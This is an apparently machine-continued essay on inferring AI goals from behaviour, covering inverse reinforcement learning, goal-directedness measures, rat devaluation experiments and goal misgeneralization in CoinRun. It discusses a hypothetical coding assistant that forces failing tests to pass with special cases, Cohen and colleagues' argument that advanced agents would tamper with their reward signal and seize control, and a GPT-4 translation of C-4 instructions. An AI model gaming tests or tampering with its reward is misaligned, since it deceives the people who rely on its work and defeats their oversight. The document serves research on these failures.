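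Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* applies the same lesson to loss signals, which reshape what a network computes but don't automatically become something the network wants to lower. We can explain his view by distinguishing target states from success metrics. A target state is a state of the world that an agent acts to bring about, such as eating an ice cream. A success metric is the quantity that gives a learner feedback on how well it is doing, such as the signal that the ice cream sets off in the brain. An agent usually acquires its target states by learning under a success metric, and it can keep pursuing them after the metric is gone. On this view, low loss was the predictor's success metric, and we can't directly infer from it what target states the predictor has, if any.

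The distinction also gives some support to the view that reward is more than a cause of past changes. An animal keeps learning while it acts, so it constantly has to choose between a food source it knows and a new one that might be better. To explain these choices, we seem to need a common measure of value that the animal is still trying to increase. The success metric then influences what it does now. The network with two levers is an intermediate case, since its weights no longer change but it still uses incoming rewards to decide what to do. A predictor with fixed weights that never sees its loss is at the opposite extreme from the animal.

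The best argument that the predictor aims at accuracy would be a version of Christiano's, namely that a network which understands how training scores it should do better than one that merely continues text. This has some force for reinforcement learning, because a policy that thinks about the grader can find actions it wouldn't find by thinking only about the task. There is much less to find in prediction, where the way to lower the loss is to get the probabilities right. If a certain opening continues with one word 70% of the time and another word 30% of the time, the average loss is lowest, at about 0.611, when the network gives exactly those probabilities. It rises to about 1.389 if the network gives the more likely word a probability of 0.99. A network that also thought about its loss would still give the 70% and 30% probabilities, so training would not favor it.

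The two descriptions imply different behavior once the network writes its own text, because its predictions then affect what comes next. A network that had the goal of predicting accurately would have a reason to make the letter easy to predict, for example by steering it towards stock phrases or endless repetition. A network that had only learned which words tend to follow others would write an ordinary letter. In training, the network's predictions never changed the text, so it neither practiced steering nor was rewarded for it. However, repetitive output alone wouldn't show that a network has the goal of accuracy, since a habit of copying earlier words would also produce it.

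In a weaker sense, "It is trying to predict the letter" might mean that the network aims at what would probably have followed the request if the request had appeared in the training text. That is like wanting an output that would score well, and it doesn't require the letter to exist. But a network can compute these probabilities without aiming at anything, just as a calculator computes sums. To support the claim that it has an aim, we would need some sign that it checks its predictions and corrects them. It could do so while reading the customer's message, where each prediction can be compared with the actual next word. If the network uses the errors to improve its later predictions, something inside it functions as a success metric, even though no one is computing a loss. That still wouldn't make accuracy a target state, since the network might use the errors only to work out what kind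 of text it is reading.

Predicting what people write also requires a network to represent what they want. A good prediction of an apology letter depends on whether the writer hopes to keep the customer or to avoid a lawsuit. An interpreter could therefore explain the letter's wording by ascribing such purposes, without settling whether they belong to the network or only to the writer it represents. Our coding assistant started out as such a predictor. When reinforcement learning then made high-scoring attempts more likely, it could have strengthened a representation of an engineer who wants to help, or of one who wants to pass the tests, before any representation of reward began to influence the assistant's behavior.

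## What can be proved about inferring goals from behaviour

When training leaves several goals possible, watching what a system does is never enough by itself to tell which one it has. Computer scientists have shown this mathematically, and their results help to identify the further assumptions an observer needs.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, the method from the cookie example, infers from an agent's behaviour a reward function that the agent could be maximizing. This is useful when people can demonstrate a skill more easily than they can specify its aim. To illustrate this, Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, asks students what they are optimizing when they ride a bicycle.

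Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, study the problem in Markov decision processes. These are models in which an agent moves between states, and the chance of reaching each next state depends only on the present state and action. Suppose we know the agent's whole policy π and know that it is optimal. Let V(s) be the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from state *s* onwards. If reward depends only on the state, then π is optimal exactly when, for every state *s* and every action *a*,

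Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where both sums run over the possible next states s′. In words, the chosen action leads on average to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

These are inequalities, so many reward functions can satisfy all of them. For example, if the reward is the same number c everywhere, such as 0 or 7, then V is c/(1 − γ) everywhere, where γ is the discount on later reward, and the two sides are equal. Any behaviour is optimal under a constant reward because all behaviour earns the same total.

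Suppose the player in a computer game starts in the middle of a corridor, and a coin always lies at the right-hand end. An agent that always goes right behaves optimally whether the coin is worth 1 or 100. It also behaves optimally if the coin is worth nothing and touching the right-hand wall is worth 1, or if every outcome is worth nothing.

Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function under which the observed policy does better than other policies by the widest margin. This excludes constant rewards, for which the margin is zero. It doesn't help us choose between the coin and the wall, because the margin is the same for both as long as the coin is always at the wall. To choose between them, we need to watch the agent in other environments. When an agent takes better actions with higher probability, watching it in sufficiently different environments can identify its reward function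 up to a constant, but only if we know how its choices depend on its rewards.

### Separating goals from mistakes

People and AI systems both make systematic mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore splits an agent into a reward function R and a planner *p*. The planner maps a reward function to a policy and includes all of the agent's biases and limitations. An observer who knows the policy π must find a pair (*p*, R) such that *p*(R) = π.

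Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that returns the policy whatever reward function it is given. Our coding assistant, which adds the special case for March, could therefore want passing tests and plan well. It could want to help the customer but systematically trust old tests too much. It could want the tests to fail and always choose the worst way to make them fail, or it could want nothing and follow a fixed rule. We can specify each of these pairs of reward function and planner so that it produces the assistant's entire policy, so watching the assistant in more projects would not rule any of them out.

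A common response to too many hypotheses is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. No compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself, because anyone who has the pair can compute π by applying *p* to R. But π plus a few lines of code is enough to build any of these pairs:

- a planner that ignores its reward function and always returns π, with a reward of 0 everywhere;
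- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

These pairs are all about as simple as a compatible pair can be, yet none is a reasonable account of what someone wants. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If (*p*, R) yields the policy, so does (−*p*, −R), where −*p* reverses the sign of any reward function before planning. The reversal takes very little code, so the two pairs are about equally complex.

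These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which any chosen pair has a very short program. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible account of a person is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. In support, they point out how much detail a sensible account has to contain. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture may be less plausible for an AI system whose mistakes are few and regular.

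To infer the agent's goals, the observer has to add assumptions about what the agent is likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One is that the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), with β above zero. This rules out the perverse planner, because it makes better actions more likely. Other researchers assume specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infer the preferences and biases together. Because people often agree about what others want, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation.

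Looking inside the agent can also help. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She might want his money and think that her cards are probably better, or she might want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confident play that his cards are better. If we could read her algorithm, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when this is above one half, or that it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is *below* one half. This would tell us which goal she has only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that, which is the problem we met with the pattern T.

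An observer who knows the complete policy can predict everything the agent will do, despite this ambiguity. The ambiguity matters to someone who wants to give the agent what it wants, or to predict how a better planner with the same goals would behave. For example, a more capable assistant that wanted to help would stop adding special cases, while one that wanted the tests to pass might add subtler ones. In practice, we have also seen only part of the policy, and we ascribe goals to predict the rest.

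### A coin that moves and a coin that disappears

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much we learn about an agent's goal from its behaviour in a new situation. The corridor example is a simplified version of a real experiment with game-playing agents. One hypothesis is that the agent seeks the coin, and the other is that it goes to the right-hand end. We assign each a probability of one half and assume that, under either hypothesis, the agent makes a mistake in 5% of levels. The table gives the probability that the agent ends up at the right-hand end.

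| Level | If it seeks the coin | If it goes to the right end |
|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right end | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Coin at the left end | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| No coin | not specified | 0.95 |

During training, the agent plays 1,000 levels with the coin at the right end and goes right in 950 of them. This record is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and each hypothesis still has a probability of one half, as it would after a million such levels.

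We now put the coin at the left end, and the agent goes right. The probability that it seeks the coin becomes

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.05.

If we had started 80% confident that the agent seeks the coin, we would now be about 17% confident. We therefore learn more from this one level than from all of training. However, the 5% error rate is an assumption about how the agent plans, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't avoid assumptions of this kind. A coin-seeker that recognised coins only when they were next to the right-hand wall would also go right, so we should check that the agent can recognise and reach the coin in its new place.

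Next we remove the coin, and the agent goes right again. "It seeks the coin" doesn't give this any probability, because it doesn't tell us what a coin-seeker does without a coin. We have to add something. The agent might search where coins have always been, and go right with probability 0.95. It might wander, and end up at the right with probability 0.5. Or it might stay where it is, and end up at the right only by mistake, with probability 0.05. If we give these possibilities weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a coin-seeker goes right with probability

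0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725.

The probability that the agent seeks the coin then falls only from 0.5 to about 0.43. If we had been sure that coin-seekers search on the right, the probability wouldn't have changed at all.

Running more levels without a coin doesn't help much. If the agent goes right every time, we become confident that, if it seeks the coin, it searches on the right. But a coin-seeker that searches on the right does exactly what the other hypothesis predicts, so the probability that the agent seeks the coin never falls below 0.6/1.6, or 0.375, however many levels we run. By contrast, if we ran ten levels with the coin at the left end and the agent finished all of them at the right, the odds would be about six trillion to one against its seeking the coin, assuming its mistakes are independent.

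Removing the coin also gives weaker evidence than moving it when the result suggests that the agent seeks the coin. If the agent doesn't go right in a level without a coin, the odds that it seeks the coin rise by a factor of 0.275/0.05, or 5.5. If it goes left to a coin that we have moved there, they rise by a factor of 19. Removing the coin would be more informative if we knew what coin-seekers do without one. We could find this out by, for example, training another agent on levels with coins in many places and then removing the coins.

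Switching off our coding assistant's grader is like removing the coin, so watching the assistant work for customers is a poor way to find out whether its goal is a high score. Giving it a document that describes a grader with unusual preferences is like moving the coin.

### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

So far we have compared one goal with another. We can also compare goals with a description that mentions no goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use Bayes' rule to turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. A *device* is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an *agent* is something that usually takes the best action for some goal. With equal prior probabilities for the two,

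P(agent | path) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability that the agent hypotheses together give to the observed path, and M_d is the probability that the device hypotheses give to it.

The test used a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When a system went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds overwhelmingly favoured a device. A system that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule did not explain the path well.

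The observer has to supply a list of goals, a model of the environment, a class of devices and the prior probabilities. Suppose we delete the magenta balloon but keep "wants the magenta balloon" on the list. Every move is now equally good for that goal, and the formulas of Orseau and colleagues give any path of *T* steps the probability 4^−T / (T + 1). The factor 4^−T is the probability of taking that path by choosing among four directions at random. Dividing by T + 1 lowers it further, because the formula allows for mistakes that are no longer possible. A system that walks straight to where the balloon used to be therefore gets no credit for wanting the balloon. To give it credit, the observer has to add the goal of reaching that square, or assume that the system believes the balloon is still there.

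MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a measure that they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a given goal, it measures how much better than random guessing we can predict the system's decisions by assuming that it pursues that goal with some level of competence. Formally, for a policy π and a utility function U,

MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

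The sum runs over the system's decisions D. Pa_D is the information available at each decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. Each model policy π* achieves some level of expected utility and is otherwise as random as possible. Maximising over these policies therefore gives the level of competence that best predicts the system's decisions.

In the paper's example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The best model policy also moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, which gives an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

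Consider the assistant that forced an old test to pass in nine projects out of ten. If its only options were to make the proper repair or force the test, its goal-directedness towards passing tests is 0.37. It also scores 0.37 towards proper repairs, because MEG gives the same value to a goal and its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly could not use simplicity to separate a goal from its opposite. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when a policy does worse than chance. The assistant would then score −0.37 towards proper repairs.

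"Measuring Goal-Directedness" interprets MEG as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed. In one experiment in a small grid, optimal policies scored lower when the goal area was enlarged, because many other policies would also have reached it. To calculate MEG, a researcher must be able to run different policies in the environment and must choose which variables could be the goal. A poor choice makes the result useless. For example, any policy without randomness is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative. MEG also describes behaviour only in the situations where it is measured. If it is measured only in training levels with the coin at the right end, the coin and the right end get the same score.

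MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero for any utility that the system's decisions can't affect, so if there is no cheese, it is zero for every policy. A mouse that searches every corner for cheese therefore gets the same score as one that wanders at random, if the model describes the grid as it really is. We could instead model the grid as the mouse takes it to be, with cheese in some unknown place, and its search would then score well. Choosing between these models is much like choosing between a *de re* and a *de dicto* report.

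### What an agent intends to cause

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) makes this choice of model explicit. It defines intention by asking whether the agent would still act the same way if an outcome were guaranteed. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start it, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

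In the formal version, an agent follows policy π and could have followed another policy π̂. It intends to cause the outcomes of a set of variables Y if

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed at the values it would have under π]

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. That is, once the outcomes are guaranteed, the alternative is at least as good. The definition takes as given the agent's utility function, the alternatives open to it and its own causal model of the world. A behavioural version requires neither the utility function nor access to the agent's beliefs. We fix the outcome and see whether the agent changes its policy. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every such change and prefers π to the alternative only when π is strictly better.

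We could apply the behavioural test to our assistant by making the March test pass regardless of which edit the assistant makes. If it now makes the proper repair, it had added the special case to make the March test pass. If it still adds the special case, it may be acting out of habit. The behavioural test doesn't show whether the assistant wanted the pass for its own sake, because Ward and colleagues count means as intended, as well as ends. To find out, we would have to guarantee a high score instead and see whether the assistant stops trying to make the March test pass.

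The behavioural test can mislead when fixing an outcome also gives the system other information. Ward and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive. But GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the substance, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

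If the target is missing, whether the agent intends to get it depends on whose model we use. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent doesn't intend any outcome that would be the same under all its policies. The corridor has no coin, so in an accurate model of it the agent doesn't intend to get one. But the agent's own model may still include a coin, and then the agent can intend to get it. Similarly, our assistant can intend to get a high score only if it thinks a grader might be running.

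### The signal and what lies behind it

The agent may face the same kind of uncertainty about its reward as we face about its goal. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, 2022) gives an example. Suppose a box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the display, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent could conclude that its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera reads. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both hypotheses fit all its experience equally well. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with "1" written on it in front of the camera. If its reward goes up, it has learned that it can raise its reward by controlling what the camera reads.

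They argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably intervene in how it gets its reward, with possibly catastrophic consequences. They assume that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as people do and plans rationally under uncertainty, including when deciding what is worth finding out. They also assume that it has no strong initial bias towards the distant cause as the explanation for its reward, that it loses little by testing, and that it has enough options and ability to take control even if people try to stop it.

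Several of these assumptions are open to dispute. Turner's argument about policy gradients casts doubt on the idea that an agent plans by working out where its reward comes from. A network that has read a lot of human writing might also be biased towards the distant cause, because "the software works" is a much more familiar idea than "the number in this variable is high", though nobody has shown how strong such a bias is. The test also has a downside for an agent that expects to be retrained if the developer notices the test. The argument that relies on these assumptions best suits an agent that keeps learning from reward. Once our assistant's weights are fixed and nothing computes a reward, it can't run the test, because no reward comes back to show the result.

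An observer outside the agent has a related problem, on which MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem. Suppose that a system's decisions D can affect a target T only through some intermediate variables S. Then

MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D)

so the system appears at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variables as towards the target. If the agent can influence its reward only through the number on the box, its behaviour can't score higher for the reward than for the number on the box. This doesn't show that the agent cares about the box. It means that an observer can't use MEG to show that the agent prefers the signal until the agent has another way to affect the signal, such as the piece of paper.

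### Does a measure of goals only measure fit?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that such measures indicate only how well a formal model fits the system it describes, rather than an objective property of that system. They direct this criticism at MEG and at attempts to detect goals inside networks, such as Xu and Rivera (2024), *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*.

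The result does depend on the model, because the observer chooses the variables, the possible goals and the description of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues say much the same about their choice of variables. Mathematical work also supports the view that several models can fit the same system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) holds that, in general, we can interpret a system as an agent in many ways, and questions whether we can in principle tell agents from non-agents. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), notes that the formal conditions for interpreting a system as having consistent beliefs are relatively weak.

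The measures can be objective even though they depend on the choice of variables, goals and environment. Two researchers who make the same choices will calculate the same MEG for the same policy, just as two people who choose the same frame of reference will measure the same speed for a train. How well a model fits a system is also a fact about the system. When the coin is at the left end and the agent goes right, "goes to the right end" fits the agent's behaviour better than "seeks the coin", whichever description anyone prefers. But a statement such as "this system has a goal-directedness of 0.37" is incomplete unless it specifies the variables, goals and environment, and the measure can't distinguish between two models that fit equally well.

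Their argument from granularity is more persuasive. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger, and we can always divide these goals further. We can distinguish any two of them by moving or replacing the cheese, but no experiment can distinguish them all. This limits how precisely we can ascribe a goal, but it doesn't make the ascription arbitrary. To predict the assistant's next edit, we may need to know whether it wants passing tests or working software, but not whether that goal depends on the day of the week.

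Other parts of the critique concern practical difficulty. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that when two mice compete for cheese, each has to reason about the other's reasoning, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out. But a question can have a definite answer even if the answer is too hard to calculate. Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. A second program, given only the networks' weights, did no better than chance at telling which task each had learned. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded. A simpler explanation, which they acknowledge as possible, is that the program couldn't interpret raw weights. The weights determine how a network sorts new examples, so running the networks on examples from both tasks should reveal what they had learned.

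*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* makes a more optimistic case for looking inside systems. It proposes interventions to distinguish merely appearing to have a goal from having a mechanism that stores information about it. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

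In one of their examples, a mouse that wants cheese is in a grid without any, so every strategy is equally good for it. They infer that on MacDermott and colleagues' definition any agent is goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. They know that MEG is zero in this case, but they point out that zero is then also the highest score any behaviour could get. This misreads MEG, which measures evidence, so a score of zero means only that the mouse's behaviour provides none. The example does show that MEG can't distinguish a mouse looking for absent cheese from a mouse wandering about. To distinguish them, we have to assume something about what the mouse believes or how it searches, and the score will depend heavily on that assumption. We can test the assumption by hiding cheese in some of the places where the mouse looks and seeing whether it stops searching when it finds some.

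## Experiments with animals and game-playing agents

Psychologists had to distinguish goals from other causes of animal behaviour long before anyone trained a network to play games. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food usually keeps pressing for a while after the food stops. It may press because it wants food and expects to get it, or because training made pressing an automatic response to seeing the lever. Removing the food doesn't distinguish between these explanations, just as we learned little about the agent in the corridor by removing the coin. Psychologists therefore also change how much the animal wants the food.

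### Rats and devalued food

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then let some of the rats eat pellets and injected them afterwards with lithium chloride to make them ill. Over several rounds, these rats came to eat fewer pellets than rats made ill at other times. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it no longer produced pellets. The rats that had developed an aversion to the pellets pressed it less than the others.

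The final test has to be run without food. If pressing still produced pellets, a rat could press out of habit, taste a pellet, dislike it and stop, so less pressing would show only that it had just learned something new about pressing. Without pellets, the rat can't learn this during the test, so to press less from the start it has to combine two things it learned at different times, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets make it ill. A habit of pressing at the sight of the lever doesn't involve any knowledge of pellets, so learning that they cause illness should not weaken it.

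Many later experiments let the animal eat its fill instead of making it ill. *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility* describes a typical procedure. Rats learn that one lever produces food pellets and another produces sucrose solution. They get an hour of free access to one of the two, and then ten minutes with both levers, neither of which produces anything. On another day the experimenters repeat the test with the other food. They summarise the result in a devaluation index,

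(V − D) / (V + D)

where V is the number of presses on the lever for the food the rat has not just eaten, and D is the number on the lever for the food it has. A rat that presses 90 times on the first lever and 30 times on the second has an index of 0.5. A rat that presses both equally has an index of 0. Tiredness and general excitement affect both levers, so a difference between the levers points to the value of the particular food.

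An index between 0 and 1 may mean that the pressing depends partly on the food's present value and partly on habit. Suppose the share that depends on value is *w*, and a full meal reduces that value to zero. If V is 1, then D is 1 − *w* and the index is *w* / (2 − *w*), so an index of 0.5 means that two thirds of the pressing is for the food. But a group would produce the same totals on each lever if two thirds of its rats pressed only for the food and the rest only from habit, so we need data from individual rats to distinguish the two cases.

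Rats reliably press a lever less when it is the one for a food they have just eaten. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* reports a two-lever test on three groups of rats with different drug treatments. All three groups showed this effect in the first five minutes, when neither lever produced food (F(1,27) = 26.33, p < 0.001). If the food's value made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand such experiments.

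The amount of training also matters, since pressing is usually thought to start out directed at the food and become a habit with long practice. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed significantly less after 45 minutes' access to the flavour they had worked for than after the same access to another flavour. They had drunk similar amounts of both, so fullness doesn't explain the difference. An animal pressing out of habit would have pressed as much in both conditions.

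A single animal can act from habit and for a goal in the same test. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* reports on rats given amphetamine, which speeds up habit formation. After the experimenters gave some of them an aversion to the food, these rats still pressed the lever as often as rats without the aversion, but they went less often to the tray where the food used to arrive (F(1,28) = 10.576, p < 0.01). The aversion had worked, but in this test it reduced only their visits to the tray. When the lever produced food again, rats that had received only saline pressed less, while rats that had received eticlopride, a drug that blocks some dopamine receptors, kept pressing for food that made them sick. Neither "the rat wants the food" nor "the rat doesn't want the food" predicts everything such a rat does, so here it makes more sense to ascribe a goal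 to particular actions than to the whole animal.

The usual progression from goal-directed behavior to habit has exceptions. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports a kind of learning that is insensitive to devaluation at first. To follow how it developed, the experimenters gave one group of rats 15 more training sessions and a second test. We therefore can't tell from the length of training alone whether an animal has a habit, and it would be rash to assume we can for a network.

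Devaluation can also show something about what the animal wants. In one set of experiments, thirsty rats learned several actions that produced drinks of different flavours. The rats performed an action less after the experimenters paired its flavour with illness, and more after they paired its flavour with sucrose. The rats had evidently learned which flavour each action produced, and not just that it produced a drink. However, pairing a food pellet with illness devalues the pellet, its taste and any pleasure in eating it all at once, so it doesn't show which of these a rat wanted.

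A failure to respond to devaluation isn't always a sign of habit. Rats that learned to press a lever for a new food while full did not press more when tested hungry, unless they had previously eaten that food while hungry. Rats seem to have to eat a food while hungry to learn that it is worth more in that state. A rat without that experience may want food and still not act on its hunger.

### CoinRun and other misdirected agents

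The corridor in the previous section is a simplified version of CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward, and the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in random places. It still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

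Other researchers have found the same thing. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues made the coin invisible, and their agent earned almost exactly as much as when it could see the coin. It had evidently been getting coins by bumping into them. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The first agent's small advantage could come from getting stuck or killed less often rather than from seeking the coin. In one level, it reached the far end and jumped up and down there indefinitely with the coin to its left.

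A little variety in training changed this behavior. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the tests. Shah and colleagues placed it anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and their agent then found coins anywhere. An agent that runs to the end sometimes misses the coin and earns nothing, but only in levels where the coin has been moved.

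Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and the agents still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Enlarging the region where the cheese could appear during training helped, but the agents continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. This approach also requires the developer to know which features to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore uses training that searches for levels where the agent falls far short of the best possible score, and finds this more robust than drawing levels at random.

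An agent can also learn to pursue a means as if it were the end. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, but only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could use every key it found. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. "It wants to open chests and thinks it needs more keys" describes this behavior badly. "It wants keys" is better, but the agent apparently didn't distinguish a key in the maze from a picture of one.

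*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses its own version of this game, which shows why the difference is hard to see during training. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake picks some up too early but still opens chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours for keys and reaches the chests late.

Unlike the agents in these games, one described by Shah and colleagues received its past rewards as input. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game, and it got a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order often went ahead, and the agent learned to follow it and to remember the order when the partner disappeared partway through. The researchers then gave it a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept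 following this partner as the penalties accumulated, and it did far worse than an agent moving at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

Unlike the rats, which changed their behaviour in a test that gave them no food, this agent did not change its behaviour even though it could observe a penalty for each mistake. Training had probably never required it to change its behaviour in response to penalties, because its partner had always known the order. Training had also included a separate exercise in predicting where the partner was, which may have made following its partner especially easy to learn. Making a reward signal available in deployment therefore doesn't ensure that a system will use it.

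### A goal of going right, or a habit?

Both teams use "goal" in a weak sense. For Shah and colleagues, behaviour is consistent with a goal if we can view it as doing some task well, and the agent need not represent the goal internally or desire to pursue it. Their definition does require ability, so when they turned the agent's view of the spheres upside down and it got stuck near the top of the map, they counted this as a loss of ability rather than pursuit of another goal. This leaves open whether the CoinRun agent wants to go right or just has a habit of doing so.

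*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay sceptical of some arguments about AI risk, gives a simple test for ascribing goals. Suppose a rat has learned to take three steps to a lever and push it. If we put the rat six steps away, it might take three steps and paw the air, or it might walk all the way and push the lever. We describe it as aiming at the lever if we expect it to walk all the way. The essay also uses a second criterion, whether the system gets around obstacles. A cactus grows spines, which serve to keep animals from eating it, but it also grows them in a greenhouse with no animals around.

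The CoinRun agent does better than the cactus. It gets past obstacles in arrangements it has never seen, where a memorised sequence of moves would soon fail. But it might manage this with a rule like "run right, and jump when something is in the way", which we would naturally call a habit. A better test would be a level in which the agent has to go left first, perhaps to a ladder behind its starting point, to get further right. An agent that wants to reach the right-hand end, and can use ladders, should go back for the ladder, while one with only the habit should run right and get stuck.

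In a different test, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it ran on through. This shows that the agent wasn't heading for the wall, but the result fits both a habit of running right and a desire to go as far right as possible.

They also applied the method of Orseau and colleagues, which compares agents with simple rules, to paths through a small grid. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading straight to the goal's former location came from an agent, and 0.0674 for random wandering that ended in a memorised route. But they constructed these paths to illustrate the types of failure, so these results aren't evidence about the CoinRun agent. The competing rules were also very simple, able to respond only to the type of square directly ahead.

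The maze agents give better evidence of a goal than the CoinRun agent does. The route to the top right corner of a maze often leads left or down, and an agent that just preferred moving up and right would get stuck in the first dead end. The description "it heads for the top right corner" therefore predicts the maze agents' behaviour better than any comparably simple habit. The CoinRun evidence so far supports only the description "it goes right and deals with obstacles", which is enough to predict that the agent will miss the coin.

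Devaluation would be harder to carry out on a network than on a rat. A researcher could train the CoinRun agent in another game where it loses points for touching the right-hand wall, then return it to ordinary levels with no reward. If it then hesitated near the end, that would suggest it had been running towards something it valued. But the extra training would change weights the agent also uses for running, so it might weaken a habit directly. The rats' aversion may also have side effects, which is one reason to compare two levers in the same animal. The game would need a similar comparison.

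### Choosing between objects when the trained one is missing

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what agents do when their trained goal may be absent. They trained agents to find an object of a given shape and colour, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Twelve agents learned one goal, and 96 learned one goal and then another. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, drawn from a set of 24 including some with new shapes and a new colour. They tested each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs and recorded which object it reached first. For an agent that had learned only to find red crosses, 23 of these pairs included a red cross and 253 did not.

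The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If two objects have equal scores, the predicted probability of choosing either one is one half. If their scores differ by 1, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring object is about 0.73. If an agent chose crosses over rings, rings over diamonds, and diamonds over crosses, no set of scores would fit its choices. Nothing in training required the agents' choices to be consistent in this way, but scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, where guessing would get about half right.

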